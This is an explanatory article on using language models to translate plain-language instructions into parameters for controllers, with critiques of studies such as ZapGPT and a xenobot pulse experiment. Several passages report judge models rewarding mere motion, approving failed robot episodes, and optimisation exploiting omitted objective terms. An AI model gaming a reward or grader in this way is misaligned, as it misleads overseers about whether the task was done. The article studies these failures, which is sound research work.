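# Using language models to turn plain-language goals into parameters for other AI controllers

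## How a sentence can set another controller's parameters

A controller is a program that uses the current state of a system to choose its next action, sometimes many times a second. A thermostat is a simple example, while other controllers steer cars, keep humanoid robots upright or regulate chemical plants. Most work only with numbers, taking in sensor readings and sending out motor commands or valve positions. A language model can translate a person's instruction, such as "drive more gently", into numbers that the controller already uses. The instruction can affect the controller only through those numbers. Work that combines language models with control engineering has accelerated since 2023, according to a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), *When control meets large language models*.

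### Why many controllers take only numbers

Some controllers are short formulas. The PID controller, the most common in industry, takes the current gap between the target and the measured value, the gap accumulated so far, and the rate at which the gap is changing, and multiplies each by a fixed number called a gain. Other controllers are planners, which compare possible sequences of actions over the next stretch of time, carry out the beginning of the best one, and then plan again from the system's new state.

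A planner compares sequences using a cost function, a formula that gives better behaviour a lower score. The formula is usually a sum of terms, with one for the task, such as the distance from a goal, and others that penalise abrupt or aggressive actions. Each term is multiplied by a number called a cost weight. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed.

Still other controllers are trained neural networks, which researchers call policies. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one for a humanoid robot. At each step the network receives 64 numbers about the robot's body: 29 joint positions, 29 joint velocities, and six numbers for the rotation and tilt of the trunk. It also receives a short history of these readings and a list of numbers that selects a behaviour, but it has no input for words. Fifty times a second it outputs target positions for the 29 joints.

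In *TeNet*, Bighashdel and Luck (2026) point out that large models that turn language directly into actions are hard to run in fast control loops or on a robot's limited onboard computer. Their own control policies contain about 40,000 network weights, the learned numbers inside a neural network. The language model that processes the instruction has 8 billion, about 200,000 times as many, but it runs only once, before the robot starts to move.

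Precision is also difficult, at least for small models. In *Neuro-Symbolic Control with Large Language Models for Language-Guided Spatial Tasks*, Ali, Saglain and colleagues (2025) asked three small language models to move one marker to the right of another by naming coordinates. Successful attempts took between 3.4 and 5 steps on average. When the same models only named the spatial relation and a small trained network moved the marker, the average fell to between 0.9 and 1.4 steps.

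### Writing numbers, or only supplying an embedding

One way to turn a sentence into controller parameters is to have a language model write the values. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026), the model receives a passenger's request, a description of the traffic scene and the car's current settings. It returns six whole-number cost weights, a reference speed and an explanation in everyday words. *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026) describes a similar system for a tracked robot, in which the model returns a structured list of weights, penalties, gains and speed limits that replaces the current one.

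In the other arrangement, a sentence encoder turns the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and generates no text. A second network, which researchers must train or evolve, converts the embedding into something the controller can use. *Giving Simulated Cells a Voice* (Le, Erikson and colleagues, 2025) represents the instruction with a precomputed embedding of 768 numbers from BERT, an early encoder, although its abstract describes combining a large language model with an evolved controller. Bighashdel and Luck use Llama-3 8B, which can generate text, but only to produce embeddings. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) maps embeddings to the functions that define a planner's problem, as an alternative to having a language model write those functions.

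A language model that writes cost weights can use its general training to connect "I am feeling dizzy" with gentler steering. An encoder only places the sentence near similar sentences, so the second network has to learn how to respond from its own training.

The embedding may also fail to capture the point of the instruction. *ZapGPT* (Le, Erickson and colleagues, 2025) compared embeddings of instructions to gather and to scatter. BERT produced nearly the same numbers for these opposite requests, while a newer encoder produced distinct ones. Embeddings are also known to handle negation poorly. *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (Le, Blackiston and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on xenobots, which are small moving clusters of frog cells. It used an encoder trained partly to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, so that "do not stop it" would have a different embedding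 from "stop it".

Language can attach to a controller at four places:

- The output signal: an evolved network, for example, turns an embedding directly into forces that push simulated cells about.
- The cost weights or the reward: new multipliers change which of its options a planner scores as best.
- The command vector: this list of numbers selects one of the behaviours that a trained policy has learned.
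- The network weights: a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the network weights of another network, generates the whole policy from a description of the task.

### A planner with two cost weights

Suppose a planner makes one decision, the speed v of a small vehicle in metres per second, by minimising

w₁(v − 10)² + w₂v²

The first term grows as the speed departs from 10. The second grows with speed itself and stands for whatever makes speed unwelcome, energy use for example. At the minimum the derivative, 2w₁(v − 10) + 2w₂v, is zero, which gives

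v = 10·w₁/(w₁ + w₂)

The speed depends on the ratio of the two cost weights. Equal weights give 5 metres per second, while weights of 3 and 1 give 7.5, as do weights of 6 and 2. If a language model responds to "go faster" by raising both weights from 1 to 2, the ride does not change. The model has to raise the first weight relative to the second.

The same holds for any reward function that adds up weighted terms. Shi and Knox (2026) write in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that "only the direction of the weight vector matters", so with two weights there is one number to choose.

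The ratio is an awkward way to set the speed. Raising it from 1:1 to 3:1 adds 2.5 metres per second, but raising it from 3:1 to 5:1 adds only about 0.8. A speed of 9 metres per second requires a ratio of 9:1. No positive weights will produce 10 metres per second or more unless somebody changes the 10 in the formula. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues include the equivalent number, the reference speed, in the interface alongside the cost weights.

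The rule that doubling every weight changes nothing does not strictly hold for their planner. The planner simulates many random candidate manoeuvres and averages them, with a candidate's share falling exponentially as its cost rises. Doubling every cost therefore gives the few lowest-cost candidates a larger share of the average. The formula also contains a large fixed penalty for risking a collision, which the language model cannot alter, so doubling all the other weights would make that penalty count for less. The system avoids both effects by dividing the model's whole numbers by their mean and multiplying the results by constants chosen by an expert. This preserves the ratios between the model's numbers while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed.

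### Two steps, and two questions about the result

The translation step turns the user's words into numbers, and the execution step turns those numbers into behaviour. In the example, translation means turning "go faster" into 3:1, and execution means solving for 7.5 and making the wheels reach that speed. Translation fails if the language model writes 1:3, which slows the vehicle to 2.5. Execution fails if the model writes 3:1 but the vehicle reaches only 4 in sand. A passenger who sees only the speed cannot tell which step failed.

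A translated goal is faithful when both steps have worked and the resulting behaviour is what the user meant. It is checkable when the user can find out whether it is faithful, before or after the system acts on it. A goal can be faithful by luck even if the user has no way to check it. What the user meant may also go beyond the words. For example, 7.5 is faster than 5, but a passenger with a train to catch may have meant 9.

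Ali and colleagues tested the execution step separately. Their language models could output only one of four labels (right of, left of, above, below), and a small network then moved one of two markers. In one condition they gave the network the correct label, so translation could not fail. The network still succeeded in only 70% of 20 trials on "right of". That figure overstates the network's skill, because both markers started at random positions, and in a square of that size about 44% of random starts already satisfy the condition before the network moves anything.

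Phi-2, one of the language models, scored 85% on the same task, higher than the correct label did. The gap is three trials with different random starts, so it is little evidence about Phi-2, but it shows that an overall success rate is a poor measure of translation. Good execution also can't make up for a bad translation, because the network, in the paper's words, "cannot correct incorrect symbolic intent".

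How easy a goal is to check depends partly on the request. Nosrati and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 for the three gains of a PID controller, specifying that the system should respond in under one second and overshoot its target by less than 20%. The model returned 10.25, 48.6 and 1.4. In simulation, the system responded within a second and overshot by about 20%, right at the limit. Because the request set numerical limits, anyone with a simulator can check whether the gains meet them.

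A request like "Drive more gently" doesn't specify any parameter values. For such requests, Martinez-Baselga and colleagues show the passenger a plain-language description of the proposed change, and the controller's new weights take effect only after the passenger confirms it. This should catch a misread request. But the passenger never sees the weights, and the same language model writes both the weights and the description, so the passenger's approval is not evidence of how the car will drive.

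After the controller has run, a person or a program has to compare its behaviour with the instruction. Where no simple measurement exists, researchers often use a judge model, a language or vision-language model that scores how well observed behaviour matches an instruction. In *ZapGPT*, the judge model receives a picture of the simulated cells and the original instruction, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The judge model in the same group's earlier system answered with one word, "clustering" or "scattering".

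A judge model can misread behaviour, so its scores can be trusted only as far as they have been checked against measurements. Le and colleagues made this check in the xenobot experiments. Given one cluster that had shown a behaviour and one that had not, the judge model ranked the right one higher 85 to 98% of the time, provided its plots contained the information the measurement relied on.

### Right numbers, wrong behaviour

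Suppose the passenger in the two-weight planner example asks for a comfortable ride because of a bad back. The language model picks 1:3, the best ratio available. The planner minimises its cost by choosing 2.5 metres per second, and the vehicle holds that speed exactly. The cost function has no term for jolts, so the vehicle still drives through every pothole. No other ratio would have steered it round them, because the interface has no parameter for that part of the request.

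Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled the effect of such omissions in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. A machine optimises an objective that counts only some of these attributes. They proved that if the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the machine could still improve its score by giving up a little of an omitted attribute for more of a counted one.

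Their worked example is a recommendation system whose designers count advertising revenue and engagement quality but leave out content diversity and community well-being. Total value rises at first, levels off, and eventually falls below where it began. The theorem assumes endless optimisation, and a planner that looks a few seconds ahead will rarely optimise that far. But it will still produce a rougher ride whenever a little more jolting improves its speed score.

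The humanoid controller is a real example of a missing term. Users can give it a reward function, which a formula converts into the command vector of 256 numbers. Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Jacobian Steer*, wanted the robot to open doors and lift shutters, but found that they could not specify these tasks with a reward. The formula takes in only the state of the robot's own body, so it cannot use a reward that depends on a door, a cube or a contact force. A language model therefore could not convey "the door should be open" to this controller through a reward function, however well it wrote the function.

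Shi and Knox propose choosing the terms before setting their weights. They start from a task in plain language and repeatedly ask why each aim matters, until "drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". They then look for a measurable stand-in for each aim, and finally fit the weights by asking a person to choose between pairs of outcomes. The procedure assumes that such a stand-in exists. Where none does, they advise breaking the aim into more concrete parts.

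A language model that can only adjust cost weights is used at the last stage of that procedure, after someone else has chosen the terms of the cost function. When those terms don't cover a request, the honest response is to refuse it, but a system that always returns a set of weights can't refuse.

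## Evolved networks that turn a sentence into forces on simulated cells

In some controllers, a neural network takes the embedding of an instruction and outputs forces, with no cost function to reweight and no stock of learned behaviours to choose from. Researchers evolve the network's weights until the forces have the right effect. Josh Bongard's group at the University of Vermont has worked on versions of this idea since at least 2019, first with single words and simulated robots, and later with whole sentences and simulated cells.

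### An earlier experiment with six words

In *Word2vec to behavior*, Matthews, Kriegman and colleagues (2019) evolved controllers for simulated robots that had to respond to six commands: "forward", "backward", "stop", "cease", "suspend" and "halt". They represented each command as a list of numbers from word2vec, an early method that gives similar lists to words used in similar ways. Before the robot moved, a small network took in the list one number at a time, which set the starting values of the network's five internal neurons. The researchers then disconnected the word input, connected the robot's sensors and motors, and ran the simulation for 25 seconds. They wrote the scoring formulas by hand, rewarding robots for travelling forwards on "forward" and for finishing close to where they began on "stop".

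In each run, Matthews and colleagues left one of the four stopping words out of training and used it as a test. A robot that stands still on the unseen word may be using that word's resemblance to the other stopping words. But three of the five training words were also stopping words, so a robot could also pass by standing still by default and memorising the numbers for "forward" and "backward". To separate these explanations, they repeated the experiment with each word's numbers shuffled into a random order, which keeps the words distinct but removes the resemblance between them. In four of the six robot bodies, robots moved less on the unseen word when the numbers were in their real order, which is good evidence that those controllers had used the resemblance.

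Word2vec does not separate opposites well. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. "Forward" and "backward" had a similarity of 0.42, higher than the 0.38 between the near-synonyms "stop" and "suspend". The robots still learned to move in both directions because evolution scored them on both words.

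### The loop from sentence to score

In *Giving Simulated Cells a Voice*, Le and colleagues replaced the robot with 100 round cells in a walled square, 500 units on a side. The cells start at random positions, bounce off the walls and repel one another when they touch. An instruction such as "cluster" affects them as follows:

1. BERT, the sentence encoder, turns the instruction into 768 numbers. The encoder is frozen, meaning that nobody changes its network weights during the experiment.
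2. A small network, which the paper calls a prompt-to-intervention network, turns those numbers into a grid of arrows. Each arrow takes two numbers, so a 2×2 grid needs 8 and a 10×10 grid needs 200.
3. The simulator fills in the space between the arrows by interpolation and pushes the cells along the resulting field of forces for 500 steps.
4. A judge model looks at plots of the result and answers with one word.
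5. An evolutionary search changes the network weights at random and keeps the changes that raise the score.

The network runs once, before the simulation begins, and its arrows then stay fixed. It receives no information about the cells' positions, so it cannot correct the arrows if they push cells the wrong way. Gathering hardly requires such correction, because four arrows pointing at the middle of the square will draw cells inwards from almost any starting arrangement. Even the eight numbers of the smallest grid can therefore express a solution.

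Le and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which only needs to compare scores. The usual way of training a neural network is to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the score. That was not possible here because the score depends on a simulation and on a word from another model, and the calculation cannot be carried through either of them.

Moondream2, a small vision-language model, judged each simulation as "clustering" or "scattering" from a graph of the average distance between cells over time, or a picture of their final positions with the arrows drawn in. The question did not include the instruction. A program then compared the model's answer with the instruction and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A network's score was its average over 30 simulations. When Le and colleagues used both plots, each counted for half.

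A judge was hardly necessary for the distance graph, since the program that drew the line could also have reported whether it went down. Using one here was a trial run for goals that nobody can reduce to a line on a graph.

### A step-size rule in reverse

Le and colleagues tried two kinds of search. The (1+1) evolution strategy keeps a single network. It copies the network, adds a small random number to each of the copy's weights, runs the copy, and replaces the original if the copy scores at least as well.

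Any search of this kind has to set the size of its random changes. The usual guide is the one-fifth rule, which *Optimal Parameter Choices Through Self-Adjustment* (2015) counts among the earliest and best known. The changes should get larger if more than a fifth of the copies improve on the original, and smaller if fewer do. A tiny change is about as likely to improve the result as to worsen it, so a high success rate usually means the changes are too small. *Linear Convergence of Comparison-based Step-size Adaptive Randomized Search* (2013) gives the same rule, with a target success rate of 0.20.

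The algorithm printed in *Giving Simulated Cells a Voice* also has a target success rate of 0.2, measured over the last five copies. But it multiplies the step size by 0.9 when the success rate is above the target and by 1.1 otherwise, which is the reverse of the one-fifth rule. Le and colleagues do not explain this, and it may be a misprint that does not appear in their code.

If they did run the rule as printed, the step size would tend to keep moving in whichever direction it had started. Small steps succeed more often, and each success would make them smaller. Failure would make the steps larger, and large random changes to a working network mostly fail. A little over 40 generations of failure would raise the step size from its initial value of 0.1 to its maximum of 5.

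The (1+1) strategy is also vulnerable to lucky scores, because it scores each network only once, on 30 random starts, and keeps that score for as long as the network survives. A network that succeeds half the time on average has about a one in twenty chance of matching the instruction in 20 or more of 30 simulations. After such a result, the search would reject later copies that were actually better.

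When scored on the distance graph alone, the (1+1) strategy improved on all four grids, from 2×2 to 10×10, across 30 runs with different random seeds. Because cells can get closer together on average while forming several separate clumps, Le and colleagues then included the picture of final positions in the scoring. With both plots, the strategy still produced a single cluster on the 2×2 and 3×3 grids, but did not do so reliably on the 5×5 grid.

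They then tried a genetic algorithm on the 5×5 and 10×10 grids. It kept 20 networks, chose parents through tournaments of eight, and made each new network by mixing the weights of two parents and adding random noise. Over 50 generations, both parts of the score improved, and the position score rose steadily on the 10×10 grid. They attribute this to the mixing of parents.

That is possible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The genetic algorithm tests 20 networks per generation, while the (1+1) strategy tests one. The genetic algorithm also keeps its noise at a fixed size, so a reversed step-size rule could not affect it. A fairer comparison would give both searches the same number of simulations and correct the (1+1) strategy's step-size rule.

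Language played little part in this. Because "clustering" was the only goal, the network always received the same 768 numbers, so the search was in effect looking for one good set of arrows. Le and colleagues later acknowledged that the system did not respond properly to instructions outside its training.

### Why ZapGPT has a different encoder

Their next system, ZapGPT, was meant to accept any sentence. BERT was an obstacle because it gives opposite requests nearly identical embeddings. A network whose output varies smoothly will turn those embeddings into nearly identical arrows, so a request to scatter the cells would have gathered them.

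BERT learned to predict missing words, and its training never required a single list of numbers to represent a whole sentence. People usually get such a list by averaging BERT's outputs for the separate words. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) measured how similar these averages were for pairs of sentences and compared the results with human similarity ratings. Over seven data sets, the average rank correlation was 0.55, lower than the 0.61 from averaging GloVe word embeddings, an older and much simpler method.

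According to *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), BERT's embeddings crowd into a narrow cone, so they all point in roughly the same direction. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) puts the similarity of unrelated sentences in encoders of this family at 0.4 to 0.7. *PromptBERT* (2022) disputes that the cone is the main reason for BERT's poor results on similarity tests. The crowding is a problem either way for a network that has to tell "gather" from "scatter".

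Sentence-BERT, the replacement, is BERT trained further on about a million pairs of sentences, which people had labelled according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Two identical copies of the encoder each embed one sentence, and a small classifier predicts the label from the two embeddings and their difference. This only works well if the encoder gives contradictory sentences distinguishable embeddings. The correlation with human ratings rose to 0.75.

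Encoders of this newer kind still have trouble with opposites, although ZapGPT's distinguished gathering from scattering. *Sentence Smith* (2025) tested a range of these encoders on sentences altered to change their meaning, and reversing a sentence's polarity fooled them in about 29% of cases.

### Evolution on a single sentence

In *ZapGPT*, Le and colleagues used a version of Sentence-BERT that turns a sentence into 384 numbers. The network expands these to 1,600, arranges them as a 5×5 grid with 64 numbers at each point, and converts the grid into arrows through layers that make neighbouring arrows vary smoothly. The simulation now has 50 cells in a 500-by-500-pixel square and again lasts 500 steps.

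The search keeps five parent networks. In each generation it makes 15 new ones by combining pairs of parents and adding noise, runs all 20, and keeps the five that score best. Because the parents run again each generation, a lucky score lasts only one generation. Le and colleagues ran 50 generations from each of 30 random seeds, on grids of 2×2, 5×5 and 10×10. The only instruction was "form a cluster".

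A larger vision-language model, Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, scored the results. It received a picture of the final positions and a prompt that asked for a brief description of the dots, quoted the user's instruction, and then asked how well the picture matched the user's goal, from 0 to 1. That number was the evolved network's entire score, and the loop used no formula for clustering.

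Scores rose significantly on all three grids. To check whether the scores reflected how the cells moved, Le and colleagues took the best-scoring and worst-scoring seeds for each grid, ran 30 new simulations with each, and measured the average distance between cells. The cells moved significantly closer together with the best seeds, but with the worst they hardly moved closer or did so inconsistently, and on the 5×5 grid the average change was near zero.

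This is evidence that the judge could recognise a cluster when the instruction asked for one. The check covers six networks from the two ends of the range, so it shows less about how well the judge ranks middling results. The distance itself could also have served as the score for gathering, but the check is harder to repeat for goals without such a formula, where a judge model would be most useful.

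### Eight sentences that evolution never scored

Le and colleagues then gave their best network eight new instructions, four asking for gathering and four asking for the opposite, and ran 30 simulations per instruction. The same judge gave the scores, and the last column shows the change in average distance from the first frame to the last.

| Instruction | Mean score | Standard deviation | Distance between cells |
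|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble the cells | 0.897 | 0.073 | fell |
| Bring all agents into a cluster | 0.673 | 0.222 | fell |
| Can you organize the objects into one cluster | 0.950 | 0.000 | fell |
| Clustering | 0.920 | 0.047 | fell |
| Could the objects be scattered away | 0.937 | 0.035 | rose |
| Drift apart from one another | 0.927 | 0.063 | no significant rise |
| Scatter apart | 0.692 | 0.267 | rose |
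| Scattering | 0.767 | 0.218 | rose |

All eight averages are significantly above 0.5. Le and colleagues conclude that the system has "a clear capacity for semantic inversion" and has learned an abstract mapping between language and movement. But elsewhere in the paper they make no strong claim that it understands the words. They base their conclusion on the judge's scores, the distances, and the visibly different patterns that different sentences produced.

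The gathering half of the result is plausible. "Assemble the cells" presumably has an embedding close to that of "form a cluster", so the network should return similar arrows.

For the scattering half it helps to look at what evolution could have shaped. Call the embedding of "form a cluster" e and the embedding of a new sentence e′, and scale both to length 1. If their cosine similarity is c, then

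e′ = c·e + √(1 − c²)·u

where u is a direction at right angles to e. The network's first layer multiplies its input by a table W of 614,400 network weights, which gives

We′ = c·We + √(1 − c²)·Wu

Every training score depended on We and none on Wu, so the value of Wu comes from the random starting weights and from mutations that happened to accompany useful ones. Even for a paraphrase with c = 0.8, the untested part has a multiplier of 0.6. If a scattering instruction had c = 0.2, the multiplier would be 0.98, and almost everything entering the next layer would be untested.

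Evolution shaped the later layers, which process both parts, so an unfamiliar sentence might still produce arrows somewhat like the trained ones. However, selection did not favour reversing the arrows for an opposite meaning, so although the change of encoder allows "scatter apart" to produce different arrows from "form a cluster", it does not make them point outwards. This is an inference from the published design, and nobody has tested it by examining the evolved networks.

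### Arbitrary forces in a walled box

The walls of the box may be enough to make untested arrows produce something that looks like scattering. Unless the arrows all lead towards one place, they will carry cells in several directions until a wall stops them. Le and colleagues report that under the scattering instructions the cells often ended up in several separate clusters at the edges and in the corners, which they attribute to the box being too small for the cells to disperse any further. Forces unrelated to the instruction could leave the cells in the same places.

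The difference would not show up in the average distance. Fifty cells placed at random in a square of this size are about 260 pixels apart on average. If the arrows push them into four equal heaps, one in each corner, the average rises to about 430, although most cells now have close neighbours. Two heaps in adjacent corners give about 255, almost the same as at the start. A significant increase in distance therefore shows that the cells moved to different parts of the box, which many arbitrary fields would also cause.

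Le and colleagues do not report a simple control, which is to give the network sentences unrelated to movement, such as "play some music". If the cells also went to the walls for those sentences, their response to "scatter apart" would not be a sign of understanding. Le and colleagues also report no test with shuffled embeddings, the control that made the 2019 robot experiment convincing.

The scattering result comes from 30 simulations of the best network, which show only that this network behaves consistently from different starting positions. The 30 random seeds also produced other evolved networks that could have been tested. If untested weights produced the scattering, different networks should respond to "scatter apart" differently, some perhaps by gathering the cells in a corner. If most of them dispersed the cells, the claim of generalisation would be much stronger.

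### A judge that receives the instruction

The scores are also hard to interpret because the judge gets only the final picture, without the starting positions. Cells at random positions already look scattered, so a network that put out no forces might score well on "scatter apart". Le and colleagues give no score for the starting arrangement, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.937 for "Could the objects be scattered away" is due to the network. They compare the scores with 0.5, the middle of the scale, but a judge could easily give more than that to a picture in which the cells had not moved.

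Unlike the one-word judge in the earlier system, this judge also receives the instruction before it describes the picture. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *D&A* that vision-language models often assume success when they know the goal. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score progress on the instruction "unfold the shirt". The model wrote a program that rewarded any change between consecutive frames, so the robot would have earned points just for moving.

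Their remedy is to use two separate calls to the model. The first describes the video without receiving the instruction, and the second compares that description with the goal. ZapGPT also has the model give a description first, but it includes the instruction in the same question, so the instruction can influence the answer.

"Drift apart from one another" scored 0.927, the third highest of the eight instructions, although the distance between cells did not rise significantly. "Scatter apart" scored lowest of the four scattering instructions, but the distance did rise. Four instructions are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support the idea that the judge's scores track distance for scattering as they did for "form a cluster".

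Wording may account for some of the variation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites a test by Jeung and colleagues in which GPT-5.1 rated recordings of real robots. For 15.3% of 613 recordings, it called the same behaviour a failure under one wording of the instruction and a success under another that differed only in vocabulary. In ZapGPT, a new wording changes both the arrows and the judge's question, so either could explain the gap between 0.673 for "Bring all agents into a cluster" and 0.920 for "Clustering".

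Mistakes of this kind do more harm in training than in a final test. Evolution keeps the networks that score best, including any that the judge overrates, and their descendants inherit the traits that earned the inflated scores. The distance measurements suggest that this did not ruin the training on "form a cluster", but that may not hold for goals that nobody has measured.

Most of these doubts would take little work to settle because the simulator is small. Researchers could rerun the same networks with unrelated sentences, have the judge describe the picture before it receives the instruction, and score the starting pictures for comparison. Le and colleagues note that checks like the one in the xenobot experiments are rare.

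These problems are less serious for a ZapGPT user than they seem, because the simulated world is so simple. The interface is a grid of arrows that anyone can inspect before the simulation starts. If all the arrows point inwards, for example, the cells will gather. Afterwards, the user can see where the cells ended up, since they are just 50 dots. If the instruction was "scatter apart" and the dots lie in four heaps in the corners, the user can immediately decide whether that was what they meant.

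## Choosing an electrical pulse for living cell clusters from an instruction

The evolutionary search behind ZapGPT could try thousands of force fields because each trial was a quick simulation. With living tissue, each trial is a laboratory experiment, and nobody can calculate beforehand how the cells will respond. For *Toward Controlling Biology with Language*, Le and colleagues ran no new experiments and used 155 archived recordings, each showing one xenobot before and after a single electrical pulse. Only the length of the pulse varied systematically, from 1 to 327 seconds, so the system has to turn an instruction such as "bring the creature to a stop" into a single number, the pulse length.

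Tufts University's *Scientists Create Novel Organism With Primitive Nervous System* describes how ordinary xenobots form. Researchers take early embryos of the African clawed frog, remove cells that would have become skin, and leave those cells to develop in a dish. The cells gather into small balls covered in cilia, hair-like projections that beat to move the balls through the water. These xenobots have no nerve cells and live for nine or ten days on nutrients stored in the embryonic cells.

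### What the pulse controls

A camera above the dish took a picture every five seconds, typically for about 40 minutes before the pulse and 40 minutes after it. Le and colleagues discarded the pictures taken during the pulse, when the electrodes produce bubbles and the electric field disturbs the dish. They compared each xenobot's speed after the pulse with its speed in the last three minutes before it.

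The threshold for movement was 0.1 pixels per second, a speed at which a xenobot takes about 15 minutes to travel its own length. By that measure, 121 xenobots were moving when the pulse began and 34 were still.

None of the 22 moving xenobots that received a pulse of 30 seconds or less stopped within ten minutes. With longer pulses, the share that stopped rose to 10 of 22, then 14 of 30, 20 of 28, and 17 of 19 for pulses above 220 seconds. Doubling the length of the pulse roughly doubled the rate at which xenobots stopped. The share moving faster than before the pulse fell from 10 of 22 after the shortest pulses to none of 19 after the longest.

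The table gives the chance of each behaviour at three pulse lengths, estimated from curves fitted to the recordings.

| Behaviour after the pulse | Xenobots that showed it | 5 s | 60 s | 240 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops within 10 minutes | 61 of 121 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| Moves faster than before | 21 of 121 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Slows down but keeps moving | 37 of 121 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
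| Stops, then moves again | 36 of 81 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Starts moving from rest | 10 of 34 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Reverses its turning direction | 10 of 59 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Le and colleagues conclude that the pulse controls stopping, continuing to move, and moving faster. Turning does not depend on pulse length. The estimates for restarting and for starting from rest fall as pulses get longer, but they come from few xenobots, and both trends could be due to chance.

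The evidence that pulses can stop xenobots is strong, but the evidence that pulses can speed them up is weaker than the table suggests. Any increase in speed counted as "faster", and a xenobot's speed drifts over tens of minutes even without stimulation. If it drifts up about as often as down, roughly half of an unstimulated group would count as faster. After the shortest pulses, 10 of 22 xenobots (45%) did. A short pulse may therefore do nothing, while a long one slows xenobots down.

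Recordings of unstimulated xenobots would settle this, but the archive has none. Le and colleagues tried to substitute for them by marking imaginary pulses in the footage from before the real one. A sound statistical test should find an effect in about 5% of such cases, but theirs found effects in 21 to 23% in each direction. They abandoned this approach and claim only that behaviour varies with pulse length, which is weaker than a claim about what a pulse does compared with no pulse.

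The result for turning applies only to this kind of stimulation. *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality* describes seven xenobots that normally swam in circles. Under vibration, they swam in straighter arcs and reached higher top speeds, then went back to circling when the vibration stopped. A different device might therefore be able to fulfill a request to change a xenobot's path.

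### A judge that does not know the pulse length

Each behaviour in the table needed its own definition, with a threshold and a time window. Nobody can write a definition in advance for every instruction a user might type, so Le and colleagues tested whether a judge model, Claude Opus 5.5, could do the labelling.

They wrote 176 instructions, covering eight behaviours and some impossible requests such as "make it photosynthesise". For each xenobot, a fresh session of the model received one figure plotting the xenobot's speed and path before and after the pulse. The model first described the xenobot's behaviour in a few sentences, then scored every instruction from 0 to 100 for how well it matched the change in behaviour. For one xenobot that had stopped completely, the model gave 85 to "Bring the creature to a stop" and 5 to "Let it keep exploring the dish".

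The figures carried random codes and did not indicate the pulse length. If the judge had known the pulse length, it could have assumed that a long pulse stops xenobots and given scores that confirmed this assumption.

Unlike the judge in ZapGPT, this one can compare the xenobot's behavior before and after the pulse, so it doesn't count a xenobot that was already still as having stopped. The judge has access to the instructions while it writes its description, but they include opposite requests, so there is no single goal it could assume the xenobot had met.

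The next table shows how often the judge agreed with the measured labels for each behaviour. Each figure is the share of pairs in which the judge ranked the xenobot that showed the behaviour above the one that did not, so guessing would give 0.50.

| Behaviour | Plots of speed and path, first 15 minutes | Plots with turning added, whole recording |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0.95 | not scored |
| Keeps moving | 0.96 | not scored |
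| Moves faster | 0.95 | not scored |
| Slows down but keeps moving | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Stops, then moves again | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Starts moving from rest | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Keeps its turning direction | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Reverses its turning direction | 0.42 | 0.92 |

For turning reversal, the judge scored 0.42 with the simpler plots. These plots show where the xenobot went but not which way it was turning at each moment, so the judge was in effect guessing. With only ten reversals in the data, 0.42 is not reliably different from the 0.50 expected from guessing. When Le and colleagues added a plot of turning and arrows along the path, agreement rose to 0.92. Agreement on restarting also rose, because the simpler plots covered only 15 minutes and many xenobots restarted later.

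Fuller plots did not always improve agreement. For "slows down but keeps moving", it fell from 0.91 to 0.82. The measured label covers only the first 15 minutes, but the judge was now scoring the whole recording. Someone still has to decide what to plot and over what period, and with a judge model those choices become part of how a behaviour is defined.

Some of the remaining disagreements came from errors in the labels. One xenobot paused for about two minutes after the pulse and then swam as fast as before. Its measured label was "stopped", because a single slow three-minute window was enough for that label. The judge gave "freeze" only 15 to 20 points, and most people who asked for a frozen xenobot would agree with the judge. Other xenobots zigzagged, reversing their heading almost every ten seconds. For these, the formula for turning direction switches between left and right almost at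 random, so it recorded reversals that the plots do not support.

### How far the agreement goes

The judge and the labels are not fully independent, because both depend on the same tracking of the xenobot's position. If the tracking program followed a bubble, the plot and the label would match but both be wrong. Le and colleagues guarded against this by tracking every recording with two methods. The positions from the two methods were typically within a fifth of a body length of each other. The precaution was necessary because a general-purpose tracker had lost the xenobot in 24% of frames.

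The study also reveals little about the effect of wording. In a single session, the judge gave paraphrases of the same request nearly identical scores, usually within about a point. The 27,280 scores for the simpler plots therefore contain little more information than one score per behaviour for each xenobot. The judge also received each figure only once, so nobody knows how much its scores would vary on a second attempt.

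Reading a speed graph is probably easier than judging a video. *RoboReward (2026)* tested models that score robot videos on a five-point scale, and the best was wrong by 0.67 points on average. Another model gave full marks to a robot that had failed to open a drawer. The agreement in the xenobot study is good evidence that this judge is reliable with these plots, but other systems would need to be checked separately.

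Judges also become less reliable when a system trains against them. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied robot policies that learned from episodes a success classifier had approved. In one round of training, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures by the policy it had helped to train. A fixed archive avoids this problem. The xenobots had finished swimming before the judge scored them, so their behaviour could not adapt to its mistakes.

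### From a sentence to a dose curve

To connect instructions with pulses, Le and colleagues used a frozen sentence encoder that turns an instruction into 768 numbers. A small trained network reduces these to two numbers, which define a dose curve: the probability that a xenobot will do what the instruction asks, for every pulse length d. For behaviours that longer pulses favour, the curve is

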